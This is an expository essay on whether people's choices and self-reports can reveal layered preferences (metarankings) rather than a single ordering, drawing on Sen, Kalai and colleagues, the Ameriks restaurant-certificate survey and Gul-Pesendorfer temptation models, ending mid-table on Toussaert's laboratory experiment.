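# Telling layered preferences from a single preference ordering with choices and self-reports

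## Why the same choices fit one ordering or a ranked family of orderings

In economics and decision theory, a preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of a person's options. It is complete if the person can compare any two options, and transitive if a person who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Standard theory assigns each person one such ordering and derives behaviour from it by assuming that the person chooses the highest-ranked option from any menu, or set of available options.

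Many people describe themselves in ways that are hard to reconcile with a single ordering. A smoker may want a cigarette and light it, yet wish not to want it. Someone who keeps all of a windfall may think it would have been better to share it. Such people seem to rank the same options in two ways and to have a view about which ranking should govern. A person whose preferences are layered in this way has two or more orderings and a ranking of those orderings. In a flat structure, one ordering accounts for everything the person chooses. The difference matters to anyone who wants to respect or promote what people prefer, because choices are a good guide to a flat structure but in a layered one may follow an ordering that the person would rather not have.

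### The weak axiom

Economists' reliance on choices goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to build the theory of the consumer on observable purchases and to drop introspection about utility. His approach, revealed preference theory, rests on a modest inference. If someone takes x from a menu that also held y, the observer may conclude at the least that this person does not prefer y to x, which is how Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, renders the axiom in words. The inference is useful only if the person does not take y the next time both are on offer. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules that out: a person who ever chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y from a menu containing x. (This version is for people who always pick exactly one option.)

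If an observer has seen the person choose from every possible menu, the weak axiom is equivalent to requiring that whatever the person picks from a large menu, they also pick from any smaller menu that contains it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, start from the fact that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a single ordering to explain all the choices. To build the ordering, the observer puts the choice from the full set first, removes it, puts the choice from the remainder second, and continues until nothing remains. For any menu, the person chose its highest-ranked member from a set that included the whole menu, so by the condition they also choose it from the menu itself.

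The axiom restricts behaviour. Three options give four menus with more than one option (one menu of three and three of two), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to choose across them. Only six of these, one for each strict ordering, satisfy the axiom. When some menus are unobserved, choices can satisfy the weak axiom even though no ordering fits them. For example, a person who takes x over y, y over z and z over x has not reversed any choice between two options, but no ordering fits all three choices. If the observer then offers all three options at once, any choice violates the axiom.

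### Sen's ranking of rankings

When a person's choices pass the consistency tests, economists have tended to read a lot into the resulting ordering. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) complained in *Rational Fools* that they expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. He thought a person with no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent but would still be something of a fool.

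His main reason for doubt was commitment, his term for acting on a principle even when another available act would leave one better off. He contrasted it with sympathy. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare partly explains the act. If knowing this leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. An observer who infers welfare from choices will misjudge the committed person, because that person has knowingly passed over the act that was best for them.

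In 1955, John Harsanyi proposed giving each person two orderings, an "ethical" one based only on impersonal social considerations and a "subjective" one based on personal interests or anything else. Sen thought this improved on a single ordering but was still too simple. People make sacrifices for a neighbourhood or a social class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone. One ordering may also be more moral than a second but less moral than a third, and two categories cannot express these degrees. Sen therefore proposed ranking the orderings themselves. If X is the set of available actions and Y is the set of all orderings of X, a metaranking is a ranking of Y.

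Sen illustrated the idea with four orderings. A ranks the options by the person's own welfare, including gains and losses through sympathy. B ranks them by isolated self-interest, with sympathy taken out. C is the ordering reflected in the person's actual choices, if they fit one. M is the most moral ordering, and it may coincide with A, B or C or differ from all three. One possible morality yields the metaranking M, C, A, B, from best to worst. It places sympathetic self-interest above the isolated kind, and the person's actual choices above both but below the most moral ordering. Sen expected that a metaranking would often leave some pairs of orderings unranked. It can express political priorities instead of moral ones, or the tastes that someone would prefer to have, such as a greater liking for vegetarian food or a weaker one for smoking.

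The acting ordering is the one that produces the choice on a given occasion. Sen's C is the case where the same ordering produces every choice. The endorsed ordering is the one the person ranks highest, whether or not they act on it. For someone who accepts the morality in Sen's illustration, that is M.

Philosophers have described a similar structure. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. He described two addicts who both take the drug. One hates the addiction and wants not to act on the craving, while the other has no view on the matter. In "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), Richard Jeffrey used decision theory to make the point that someone can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference. A second-order preference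 is a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

Frankfurt's addicts behave the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices. Sen acknowledged that his structure demands much more information than anyone can collect by watching people choose, because choices reveal at most ranking C. The rest has to come from introspection and communication, and he sketched a way of questioning people to get it.

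### One pattern of choice, 720 metarankings

A small example shows how much "at most C" leaves open. Someone receives a sum of money and has three options: keep all, give a little, or give half. The observer sees this person choose from every menu. They keep everything whenever possible, and otherwise give a little rather than half. These choices satisfy the weak axiom and fit exactly one strict ordering: keep all, then give a little, then give half.

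Three options allow 3! = 6 strict orderings, and a strict and complete metaranking arranges those six from highest to lowest in one of 6! = 720 ways. If a person may act on any ordering, whatever its place in the metaranking, all 720 agree with what the observer saw. The ordering the person acts on, which starts with "keep all", can stand anywhere in the metaranking. It ranks highest in 120 of the 720, which means the person endorses it. In the other 600, the person endorses a different ordering, such as one that puts giving half first, and acts against it on every occasion. If metarankings may be incomplete, as Sen allowed, there are even more possibilities.

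Suppose instead that people must act on their top-ranked ordering. Then 5! = 120 metarankings remain, all with "keep all, give a little, give half" at the top and the other five orderings arranged differently below it. The observer now knows the endorsed ordering, but only by assuming that people act on what they endorse. That assumption rules out the reluctant smoker before the observer examines any evidence.

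More observations of the same kind would not help, because the observer has already seen every menu and a consistent person will give the same answers again. This is a failure of identification, which means that no amount of such data can rule out all but one of the rival structures. A probabilistic treatment does not solve the problem either. Suppose the observer begins with all 720 metarankings equally likely and assumes that people act on their top-ranked ordering with probability one half and on each of the other five with probability one tenth. After seeing the choices, the observer should put the probability that this person endorses keeping everything at one half. That is up from one in six, but it is just the assumed chance that people act on their top-ranked ordering. If the observer had assumed a chance of nine tenths, with the other five orderings equally likely to share the rest,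 the same choices would have given nine tenths.

Silva-Leander reaches a related result with only two orderings per person. One represents self-centred motives, including sympathy, and the other represents reasoned motives, which he assumes members of a group share. He calls the second a meta-preference, but it ranks outcomes rather than orderings, so it is closer to Sen's M than to a metaranking. Given two options x and y, each ordering can favour x, favour y or be indifferent, which makes nine combinations. Silva-Leander assumes that a person chooses both options if the orderings conflict, and neither if both are indifferent. The person then chooses x alone in three combinations, where both orderings favour x or either one does while the other is indifferent. An observer who sees this choice can infer that neither ordering favours y, but cannot tell which motive produced it. Without further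 information, Silva-Leander gives the two motives equal probability.

The observer can infer even this much only by assuming that people choose both options when their orderings conflict. That assumption excludes the case at issue, in which a person acts on one ordering against another. A smoker, for example, cannot both smoke and abstain. If a conflict can end in the choice of x, five of the nine combinations fit that choice, and the observer can no longer infer that neither ordering favours y.

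### When choices are inconsistent

Some choices fit no single ordering, though critics and defenders of standard theory sometimes talk as if any choices would. Of the 24 ways to choose among three options, 18 do not fit one. The question is what an observer may conclude from seeing one of those 18.

One case that Kalai and colleagues analyse is a person who picks the most moral option on the menu unless it requires too great a sacrifice, in which case they pick the best option for themselves. Under a similar rule, the person picks the most moral option if it is moral enough to be worth doing, and otherwise picks the best option for themselves. Both rules use a moral ordering and a selfish one. In the giving example, with giving half as the most moral option, they produce the choices in the last two columns below. Under the first rule, giving half is too great a sacrifice, but giving a little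 is not. Under the second, only giving half is moral enough to be worth doing.

| Menu | Keeps what they can | Moral up to a price | Half or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, give a little, give half | Keep all | Keep all | Give half |
| Keep all, give a little | Keep all | Give a little | Keep all |
| Keep all, give half | Keep all | Keep all | Give half |
| Give a little, give half | Give a little | Give a little | Give half |
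| Does one ordering fit? | Yes | No | Yes |

The person who is moral up to a price gives a little when that is the most they could give, but keeps everything when giving half is also an option, which violates the weak axiom. The "half or nothing" person is just as divided while deliberating, yet their choices fit a single ordering, with giving half first, keeping all second and giving a little last. Kalai and colleagues show that choices made by this second rule always fit a single ordering. So whether we can detect two motives from a person's choices depends on a detail of how the person combines them.

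One ordering can fit even the inconsistent column if the observer redescribes the options. "Give a little when half was possible" and "give a little when it was the most one could give" become different options, which the ordering can rank far apart. The observer can also fit a second-order preference into the ordering by including the wish to have different preferences in the description of the outcome. Some redescriptions are sensible. A guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake probably wants to avoid looking greedy, and a description by size alone omits that. But if every option counts as new whenever the menu changes, no option appears on two different menus, so no choice can contradict another and the weak axiom rules out no pattern of choices.

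The alternative is to keep the descriptions fixed and allow more orderings. Kalai and colleagues ask how few orderings are needed if each choice only has to be the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. They show that n − 1 orderings are enough for any choices among n options. Let b be an option that the person does not choose from the full set. For every other option a, there is an ordering that ranks a first and b second, which gives n − 1 orderings. If the person chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ordering that ranks a first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu cannot be the full set, so some option x is missing from it, and b is the best available option in the ordering that ranks x first.

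So two orderings always suffice for three options. If b is "give a little" for the person who is moral up to a price, the construction yields the pair that actually drives the behaviour: the selfish ordering (keep all, give a little, give half) and its moral reverse. But b could also be "give half", since the person does not choose that from the full menu either. The construction then yields "keep all, give half, give a little" and "give a little, give half, keep all". This pair fits every choice equally well, but neither of its orderings puts giving half first. With descriptions fixed, the choices show that one ordering is not enough, but not which two the person has, let alone which of the two the person would stand by.

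The number of orderings needed to explain someone's choices is not a reliable guide to how they think. Kalai and colleagues calculate that a guest who always takes the second-largest of n slices needs log₂ n orderings, rounded up, or three for eight slices. A taste for cake and a dislike of seeming greedy explain the habit more naturally. They also prove that as n grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than n − 1 orderings tends to zero. Their measure is informative when the number of orderings is small. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) notes that the model is not testable without a limit on that number, because each menu can be assigned its own ordering with the chosen item at the top.

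In a related class of models, called two-stage models, a person first cuts the mendown to a shortlist, through inattention or by some rule, and then applies one ordering to what remains. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2024) shows that in many of these models an observer can identify preferences only if the choices are inconsistent. Suppose someone takes x whenever it is available. They may like x best, or their shortlist may have contained only x, in which case their preferences made no difference. Inconsistent choices can reveal a preference. Suppose instead that the person takes y from a menu of x and y, but takes x when z is added. If overlooked options don't affect the rest of the shortlist, z must have been on it when the person chose x, so they preferred x to z.

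The loss of information is large. The experimental data that Freer and Nosratabadi examined allowed 45 pairwise comparisons. Under the single-ordering model, choices revealed 28 of them on average, or 63%. Under the best of four prominent two-stage models, they revealed about one, or 2%. The figure rose to about 20% when Freer and Nosratabadi assumed that at least two options always reach the second stage. They conclude that the problem is how economists have modelled the shortlist, not the idea of two stages. A shortlist is not a metaranking, so the result does not carry over directly, but anyone who adds an unobserved layer to the model similarly needs new data or another assumption to make up for the lost information.

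### Whether anything but choice counts as evidence

Even if a layered structure fits whatever a flat one fits, it may not be worth using. Timothy Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, objected that models which give a person several utilities add nothing testable to a model with one. He also saw strong advantages in assuming that a person can rank all their possible actions on a single scale. It is hard to say what choosing means if the chooser cannot rank the alternatives in some way, and judgements of economic efficiency require that a person can compare the world before and after a change. Mark Lutz (1993) defended the multiple approach in *The Utility of Multiple Utility*, and Brennan replied in *The Futility of Multiple Utility* (1993).

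The objection is correct about consistent choices among ordinary options, as the 720 metarankings illustrate. The point about choosing is less damaging, because a layered account accepts that someone who acts has in some sense settled on an option. It includes the ordering the person acts on and adds that the person may not endorse it. The force of the remaining charge, that the layered account is untestable, depends on which evidence one admits. If choices among options are the only evidence, an endorsed ordering that differs from the acting one makes no observable difference. If people's own accounts of what they would rather want also count, two people with identical choices can give different answers, which can distinguish a layered structure from a single ordering.

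Some economists accept only choices as evidence of preferences. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016), Christopher Clarke writes that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended nearly all the views behind this position in a 2008 paper. Clarke separates two of these views. He accepts that "Eve prefers lobster to steak" is shorthand for a claim about what Eve would choose, but he rejects the view that only observed choices can support or undermine that claim.

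Clarke imagines a study in which researchers spend a year offering 20 people different bundles of Coke and Pepsi. They find that a single number per person summarises all of that person's choices, and that the electrical response of a person's skin while drinking Coke predicts this number very well. They can now estimate the number for a thousand people without observing a year of choices from each. The hypothesis is only about choices, but skin responses are good evidence for it. Clarke adds that introspective reports could also serve as evidence in this way.

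This widens the evidence, but it does not by itself help to find a second layer. If "prefers" is only shorthand for a pattern of choices, including those a person would make in circumstances that never arise, then two people who would choose alike in every circumstance have the same preferences by definition. A skin response may help to predict the pattern, but on this reading it cannot reveal anything more. Clarke does not claim, however, that describing choices is the only aim an economist may have. He imagines a man, Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware when he would rather rent films. A model that overstates Adam's taste for kitchenware will predict his spending better. Clarke advises accepting that model to describe what Adam buys, but rejecting it to describe his psychology. Whether a person's preferences are flat or layered is a question about psychology.

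The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be mental rankings that cover everything a person finds relevant to a choice, including moral commitments, and he points out that nobody can infer them from choices without premises about beliefs. Two friends may eat at the same restaurant, one because she likes it best and the other because he wrongly thinks his favourite is closed. They make the same choice but have different preferences. If Hausman is right, economists who claim to use choices alone already rely on other information, and admitting a little more of it is no great departure. But his view supports Sen less than one might expect, because if a preference already includes every consideration that moves a person, commitment is part of the ordering the person acts on and does not compete with it. A committed giver then has one ordering in which duty counts for a lot. To show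 a layered structure, one would need a sign that the person has an attitude towards the ordering itself, like a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes.

Such a sign can be an action as well as a statement. People can also choose which menu to face tomorrow, or pay to put an option out of reach, and a person who wants to restrain the ordering they act on may do so where a contented person would not. They may voice regret, avoid a situation in which they expect to act badly, or work to change their own tastes, which the economist Albert Hirschman considered the best test of a metapreference. For each kind of evidence, we can ask whether it shows that the person has more than one ordering and whether it shows which one the person ranks higher. Answering the first question does not settle the second. If someone keeps everything on Monday and gives half on Tuesday, they may well have two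 orderings, but the observer still does not know which day the person would call the lapse.

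## Asking people for their ideal: a survey on restaurant certificates

The most direct way to learn which choice a person would call a lapse is to ask them. Most economic models of self-control already assume that the person could answer. In these models, a person has an ideal action in mind, is tempted away from it, and strikes a balance between the two. *Measuring Self-Control Problems* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) built a short questionnaire on that assumption.

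### Ten dinners over two years

Respondents imagined they had won ten certificates, each good for a "dream restaurant night" for two, at the best table, with an unlimited budget for food and drink. They could use the first one that evening, and any left after two years expired. Ameriks and colleagues wanted a prize too expensive for most people to buy for themselves, so that it would not just replace dinners respondents would have paid for anyway. They also wanted a prize that came in parts, because a single trip of a lifetime leaves little to spread over time.

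Respondents then answered four questions. How many certificates, "from your current perspective", would you ideally use in the first year and how many in the second? Would you be tempted to use more in the first year than would be ideal, to keep more for the second, or neither? If you gave in to the temptation, how many would you use in each year? On your "most accurate forecast of how you think you would actually behave", how many would you end up using in each year? The expected-ideal gap is the first-year forecast minus the first-year ideal. Someone who would ideally use five certificates in the first year but expects to use seven has a gap of +2. A negative gap means the person expects to use fewer than their ideal in the first year.

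In February 2003 the questionnaire went to about 2,500 clients of TIAA-CREF, a pension provider for staff at American universities and similar institutions, all of whom had answered two earlier surveys about their finances and attitudes to money. Of these, 1,632 replied, and 1,520 remained after Ameriks and colleagues removed people who had skipped a key question or who put no value on the prize. The group was unusual in that just over a third had doctorates, median net worth was about $500,000, and the median respondent had no personal debt.

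Nearly 60% thought an equal split ideal. Among the others, almost eight times as many leaned towards the first year as towards the second, and more than 15% of all respondents wanted every dinner in the first year. The forecasts were more spread out, with fewer than half expecting an equal split. The gaps were mostly small:

| Forecast minus ideal, first year | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
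| +3 to +5 | 19 | 1.3% |
| +2 | 39 | 2.6% |
| +1 | 113 | 7.4% |
| 0 | 1,059 | 69.7% |
| −1 | 141 | 9.3% |
| −2 | 94 | 6.2% |
| −3 to −9 | 55 | 3.6% |

About 30% of respondents expected to miss their ideal, usually by one or two dinners. More people expected to use too few certificates in the first year (290) than too many (171), which is surprising because economists usually associate poor self-control with consuming too much too soon.

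### The gap and wealth

People's answers were related to their wealth, which would not be expected if they had answered at random. Ameriks and colleagues had complete financial data for 374 respondents and compared the gap with net worth, controlling for age, income, education, occupation and marital status, among other things. Each extra certificate in the gap was associated with about 14% less net worth (a coefficient of −0.146 on the logarithm of net worth, with a standard error of 0.048). They estimated that the average person who expected to overshoot had about 20% less than someone with no gap, and the average person who expected to undershoot had about 25% more. The ideal on its own had no explanatory power, so people who wanted most of their dinners early were no poorer than people who wanted to wait, provided they expected to follow their ideal.

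The relation was strongest for money that is easy to spend. Among respondents under 65, each extra certificate was associated with about 25% less in financial assets outside retirement accounts, while the link with retirement savings was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of temptation predict this pattern because it is harder to withdraw money from a pension than from a bank account.

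These results rest on few people, since only 47 of the 374 expected to overshoot and 81 to undershoot. The wealth figures came from the survey of January 2000, three years before anyone heard about the certificates. The answers therefore fit what people had already accumulated, but this doesn't show that a stated ideal predicts what someone will do next. Nobody won any dinners, so nobody could check the forecasts either.

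### What "ideal" might mean

Two winners might each eat seven dinners in the first year and three in the second, though one thinks this split ideal and the other would have preferred five each year. Like Frankfurt's two addicts, they behave the same way, but their survey answers differ. If both foresee what they will do, the gap between expected and ideal first-year dinners is zero for the first winner and +2 for the second. If the second winner's ideal comes from an ordering they rank above the one they act on, the gap is a sign of a layered structure.

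That condition may well fail, because respondents can interpret "ideal" in different ways. Some may treat it as a plan and give the same number for their ideal and their forecast. Their gap is zero even if they are strongly divided, so the 1,059 people with no gap need not all be content. Others may report a social norm, such as five and five, which is what a moderate person is supposed to want and also the easiest answer to give. Still others may describe what they would do if life were easier. A parent who would love five dinners out this year but expects to find a babysitter for only three has a gap of −2 and no inner conflict, since a single preference ordering and the shortage of babysitters explain both answers.

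The answers about temptation indicate roughly how common this last case is. If temptation pulls people away from their ideal, their forecast should lie between the ideal and what they would do if they gave in completely. That held for 1,173 of the 1,448 people who gave usable answers. Most of the exceptions, 235 people, reported no temptation but still expected to miss their ideal. Of all the exceptions, 211 expected to use fewer certificates than their ideal, and they make up nearly three quarters of everyone with a negative gap. Ameriks and colleagues suggest that these people may be too busy at work or at home, or that being tempted to consume less makes little sense to them. The gap is therefore poor evidence of a second ordering for most people who expected to undershoot. It is better evidence for people whose answers fit the temptation model, and the link between the gap and wealth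 tended to be stronger when Ameriks and colleagues kept only these people.

A different wording removes part of the ambiguity. In *Which choices merit deference?*, the economist João Ferreira (2022) describes an experiment in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012) gave 929 people hypothetical dilemmas, such as choosing between a job with more sleep and less pay and one with less sleep and more pay. Participants then answered two questions about each dilemma, and in both they were to suppose that they had only these two options. One question was which option they thought they would choose, and the other was "which would you want yourself to choose?" The answers differed in 28% of 7,302 pairs. Because both questions fix the options, a wish for easier circumstances less readily explains the difference. The second question also comes closer to measuring a second-order preference, since it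 concerns the person's own conduct. But people may still answer with what they think they are supposed to want.

Even if someone reports their ideal sincerely, we learn only the top of their preference ordering. There are eleven ways to divide ten certificates between two years, and someone who names a favourite has not said how they would rank the other ten divisions or how much they would mind not getting their favourite.

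### Asking which ordering is closest

In *Rational Fools*, Sen described a way to measure how much people mind, based on unpublished discussions with the mathematician and economist Ken Binmore in 1975. The person first ranks the options by their own welfare. The questioner then presents other orderings of the same options and asks which is closer to that ranking, much as a police officer putting together a picture of a suspect asks a witness which of two faces looks more like him.

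If someone ranks a over b over c, swapping a and b gives the ordering b, a, c, and swapping b and c gives a, c, b. Suppose that reversing a strong preference takes an ordering further from the original than reversing a weak one does. Then if b, a, c feels further from the original than a, c, b does, the difference in welfare between a and b must be larger than the difference between b and c.

To see the method's limits, let p be the difference between a and b, and let q be the difference between b and c. Suppose the distance between two orderings is the sum of the differences for the pairs they rank in opposite order.

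| Ordering | Pairs it reverses | Distance from a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | b and c | q |
| b, a, c | a and b | p |
| c, a, b | a and c, b and c | p + 2q |
| b, c, a | a and b, a and c | 2p + q |
| c, b, a | All three | 2p + 2q |

If p is larger than q, the table runs from closest to furthest. If q is larger, the top two rows change places, and so do the next two. The questioner can therefore tell from a complete closeness ranking which difference is larger, but not by how much. To learn more, they can ask about departures from the closeness ranking itself. When p is larger, that ranking begins with the original ordering at distance 0, then a, c, b at distance q, then b, a, c at distance p. Swapping the first two orderings reverses a difference of q, and swapping the second and third reverses a difference of p − q. If the person considers the second swap a larger departure than the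 first, p − q is larger than q, so p is more than twice q. Sen maintained that with rankings of higher and higher order a questioner could measure the differences as precisely as they liked.

Few people would have the patience to go through all 39,916,800 possible orderings of the eleven ways to divide the certificates. Sen offered the procedure only to illustrate what questioning can add, not as the best way to learn about someone's welfare.

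The method also can't identify layers of preference, because it ranks orderings by how closely they resemble one the questioner has already picked out. A metaranking would rank them by which the person would rather act on. Suppose two people keep all of a windfall, one happily and one with shame. Both can agree that "keep all, give half, give a little" is closer to their selfish ordering than "give a little, keep all, give half" is. Their strengths of preference within the selfish ordering are the same, but only one of them wants to be rid of it. To find out which one, the questioner still has to ask each person which ordering they would rather act on.

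### Why believe the answers?

An economist who distrusts such questions will say that respondents have no reason to think hard or be honest, because someone who writes "5" on a form gives up nothing, whereas someone who buys a dinner gives up money. Sen doubted that people are honest only when they gain from it. He imagined how they would behave if they always gave the answer that benefited them most. A stranger asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way, and the stranger agrees, intending to open it in case it contains something valuable. Sen was discussing surveys in which respondents could gain by lying about how much they valued a public service. Respondents gain nothing by lying about imaginary certificates, so carelessness is a bigger worry than lying.

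Carelessness alone would not produce the link with wealth, because random errors tend to hide such a relation. But the link could also arise if people who find it hard to spend money on themselves both save more and leave certificates unused, without thinking that either habit falls short of an ideal. Ameriks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a connection between the gap and other factors that strongly affect wealth.

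The wish to look good is harder to deal with, because it can distort the gap in either direction. A respondent who wants to seem disciplined may hide a gap by lowering the forecast to match the ideal, while one who wants to seem to have good values may create a gap by stating a more moderate ideal than they hold. The same wish weakens some of the supporting evidence. Ameriks and colleagues found smaller gaps, in either direction, among people who described themselves as dependable and organised, but someone eager to seem reliable would give the flattering answer to all of these questions. The link with wealth is less affected, since respondents had reported their assets three years earlier for another purpose. And the many people who said that their ideal was to use all ten certificates in the first year were evidently not trying to appear restrained. Respondents would be more tempted to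 misreport their answers to questions about charity or drinking than to questions about free dinners.

Ferreira concedes that deception, framing and strategic motives can distort self-reports, which are reliable only when people answer honestly, with enough information and after reflection. He still thinks observers should collect them, because they can help when choices conflict. In his example, Norah chooses an apple for next week but chooses a chocolate bar when the time comes. An observer who trusts only choices that stay the same across time and context cannot tell which is better for her. An observer who trusts deliberate choices will probably favour the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah which choice she would now want herself to repeat. She may well say the chocolate, in which case a theorist who treats every departure from a plan as a mistake has misjudged her.

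Ferreira argues that such reports help separate preferences that match what people judge good for them from those that don't, and that they bear on parts of well-being such as living by one's values and avoiding regret. He also thinks they show more respect for people's authority over their own lives. Robert Sugden objected in 2004 that appealing to metarankings moves authority from everyday decisions to a supposed higher moral self. Ferreira answers that respecting people means respecting the choices they want respected, which need not be the moral ones, since a smoker may want to quit simply to save money.

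A theorist committed to a flat structure can treat each of these answers as one more choice. On this view, the respondent has a single ordering over combinations of what to do and what to say, with "use seven and call five ideal" near the top. Nothing the respondent writes can refute this, for the same reason that no choice can refute an ordering whose options change with every menu. But the theorist then needs a separate explanation for why people who prefer to give such answers also tend to have less money in the bank. If the answer describes a conflict that the respondent also has with spending, that conflict explains both the answer and the lower bank balance.

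That reply makes it reasonable to take the answer as a report, but it doesn't settle how much authority the reported wish has. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, with no special standing when desires conflict. Someone brought up to think restaurants wasteful might give two dinners a year as their ideal, expect to have five, and decide on reflection that they ought to lose the scruple. Ferreira's measure allows for this because he doesn't assume that what people want themselves to choose is stable. But without that assumption, a single answer records only what a person endorses on one occasion, which is far less than a metaranking.

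Sceptics might be more impressed by respondents who would act on their ideal. Ameriks and colleagues asked whether people would reserve some of the certificates for use in one year only, which is a form of precommitment (restricting or penalising one's own later options). Of 1,369 people who gave usable answers, fewer than 10% chose limits strict enough to rule out what they expected to do, although about 30% had a gap between their ideal and what they expected. Many others set limits that would have made no difference to them. Ameriks and colleagues suggest that some people value the freedom to change their plans more than they mind missing their target, while others like to have a definite plan. A person can therefore be sincere about an ideal, expect to miss it, and still decline to restrict their later options.

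## Choosing which options to face: a laboratory test of temptation

Conversely, some people expect to behave just as they would like and still prefer to have fewer options. Someone who knows they will order the vegetarian dish may pick a vegetarian restaurant anyway, to avoid spending lunch wanting a hamburger. An observer might detect this preference from their choice of restaurant, but not from their order, which would be the same anywhere.

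### What a menu is worth

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model around this lunch. In the morning the person chooses a menu, and at lunchtime they choose a meal from it. If they prefer a menu with only the vegetarian dish to one with both dishes, the hamburger tempts them. If they also prefer the menu with both dishes to one with only the hamburger, they expect to resist, because adding the vegetarian dish helps only if they will order it. A person who expects to give in is indifferent between the menu with both dishes and the one with only the hamburger.

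In standard theory a menu is worth as much as its best item, so removing the others changes nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer let an option lower the value of a menu even if the person never picks it. They give each option x two numbers. The first, u(x), is how good the person considers x when it is the only thing on the menu, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is then

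U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between what they would choose if nothing tempted them and what tempts them. If the pick is x, the menu is worth u(x) minus the amount by which the most tempting option exceeds x in v. That amount is the self-control cost, the unpleasantness of resisting a tempting option that is available.

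Suppose someone can work or read a story. Work has u = 10 and v = 0, and the story has u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 (work; the story has 9) | 5 | 5 |
| Story only | 9 | 5 | 4 |

With both options available, this person works, but having to resist the story makes the menu worth 5 less to them than work alone. They would give up as much as 5 to have the story removed, even though they won't read it. If the story's v rose to 7, its total would be 11 and they would read it. The menu with both would then be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as the story alone.

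An observer who sees only choices from menus cannot tell the person in the table from someone who has no interest in the story, since both work whenever they can. Their rankings of menus differ, because only the uninterested person is indifferent between "work only" and "both". In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) describe someone who gives in to temptation, eating high-calorie meals whenever they are on the menu but avoiding menus that include them. Someone who simply enjoys such meals would not avoid those menus.

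Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus fits their formula exactly when it meets four conditions. Three are versions of standard conditions in the theory of choice under risk: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu in equal proportion does not change their order. The fourth condition, set betweenness, is new. If a person ranks menu A at least as high as menu B, the menu that combines them ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. In the example, 5 lies between 10 and 4. Set betweenness reflects the idea that an option the person does not pick cannot improve a menu, and that only the most tempting option can make it worse.

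Set betweenness excludes some sensible behaviour. People who do not know what they will want may rank "both" above either option alone, and people who would feel guilty about reading when they could have worked may rank it below either one. Uncertain temptation can also break the condition. Suppose someone will crave either cake or crisps, with equal probability, and will give in if the craved food is there. They will give in half the time when the menu is fruit and cake or fruit and crisps, but every time when it has all three, so the combined menu is worse than either smaller one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness is too restrictive for a theory of temptation.

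Suppose a person's full ranking of menus, including menus of lotteries, satisfies all four conditions. If the person has self-control and neither u nor v is constant or a rescaling of the other, the ranking determines both numbers apart from their zero points and a shared unit. An observer could therefore use the ranking to learn how tempting the story is, even if the person never reads it.

### A dull task and a good story

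Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people among 120 participants at New York University. She needed something tempting that they would think they should resist and could not easily get after leaving the laboratory, so she made them curious about each other. Every participant had ten minutes to write down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened its envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised.

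Toussaert then introduced the task, which was to spend up to an hour (in practice 45 minutes) watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, participants had to give the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story during the task was paid for only four of the five answers, so reading could cost $2. Participants ranked three menus, with ties allowed: "work only", which removed access to the story; "story only", which guaranteed that they would see it and paid for four answers; and "both", which let them decide during the task.

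In any such test, people who remove a temptation and get the menu they want never face it, so nobody learns whether they would have resisted. Toussaert therefore assigned menus by lottery. Participants had a 50% chance of receiving "both" regardless of their ranking. Otherwise the computer drew one of the three menus, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% for the first, second and third choice. Someone who ranked "work only" first and "both" second had a 25% chance of getting "work only" and a 65% chance of getting "both" and having to choose, before any trades. Ranking a menu higher always raised the chance of getting it, so participants with strict preferences did best by reporting them honestly.

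People who were indifferent lost nothing by reporting a strict ranking, so Toussaert also tested whether participants would give up money or time to get a menu they ranked higher. She offered them a series of trades to replace their second choice with their first, or their last with their second. Some participants could pay between 1 and 50 cents, and others could do between one and ten extra minutes of unpaid work. In the last column of the table, a menu counts as better than the next only if the participant would give up money or time for it.

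| Menus from best to worst | What the ranking suggests | By ranking alone | With the payment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work only, both, story only | Tempted, expects to resist | 43 | 28 |
| Work only and both tied, story only | Not tempted | 11 | 36 |
| Both, work only, story only | Wants to keep options open | 25 | 13 |
| Work only, story only, both | Guilt, or fear of choosing wrongly | 8 | 10 |
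| Work only, both and story only tied | Tempted, expects to give in | 3 | 3 |
| All other rankings | | 30 | 30 |

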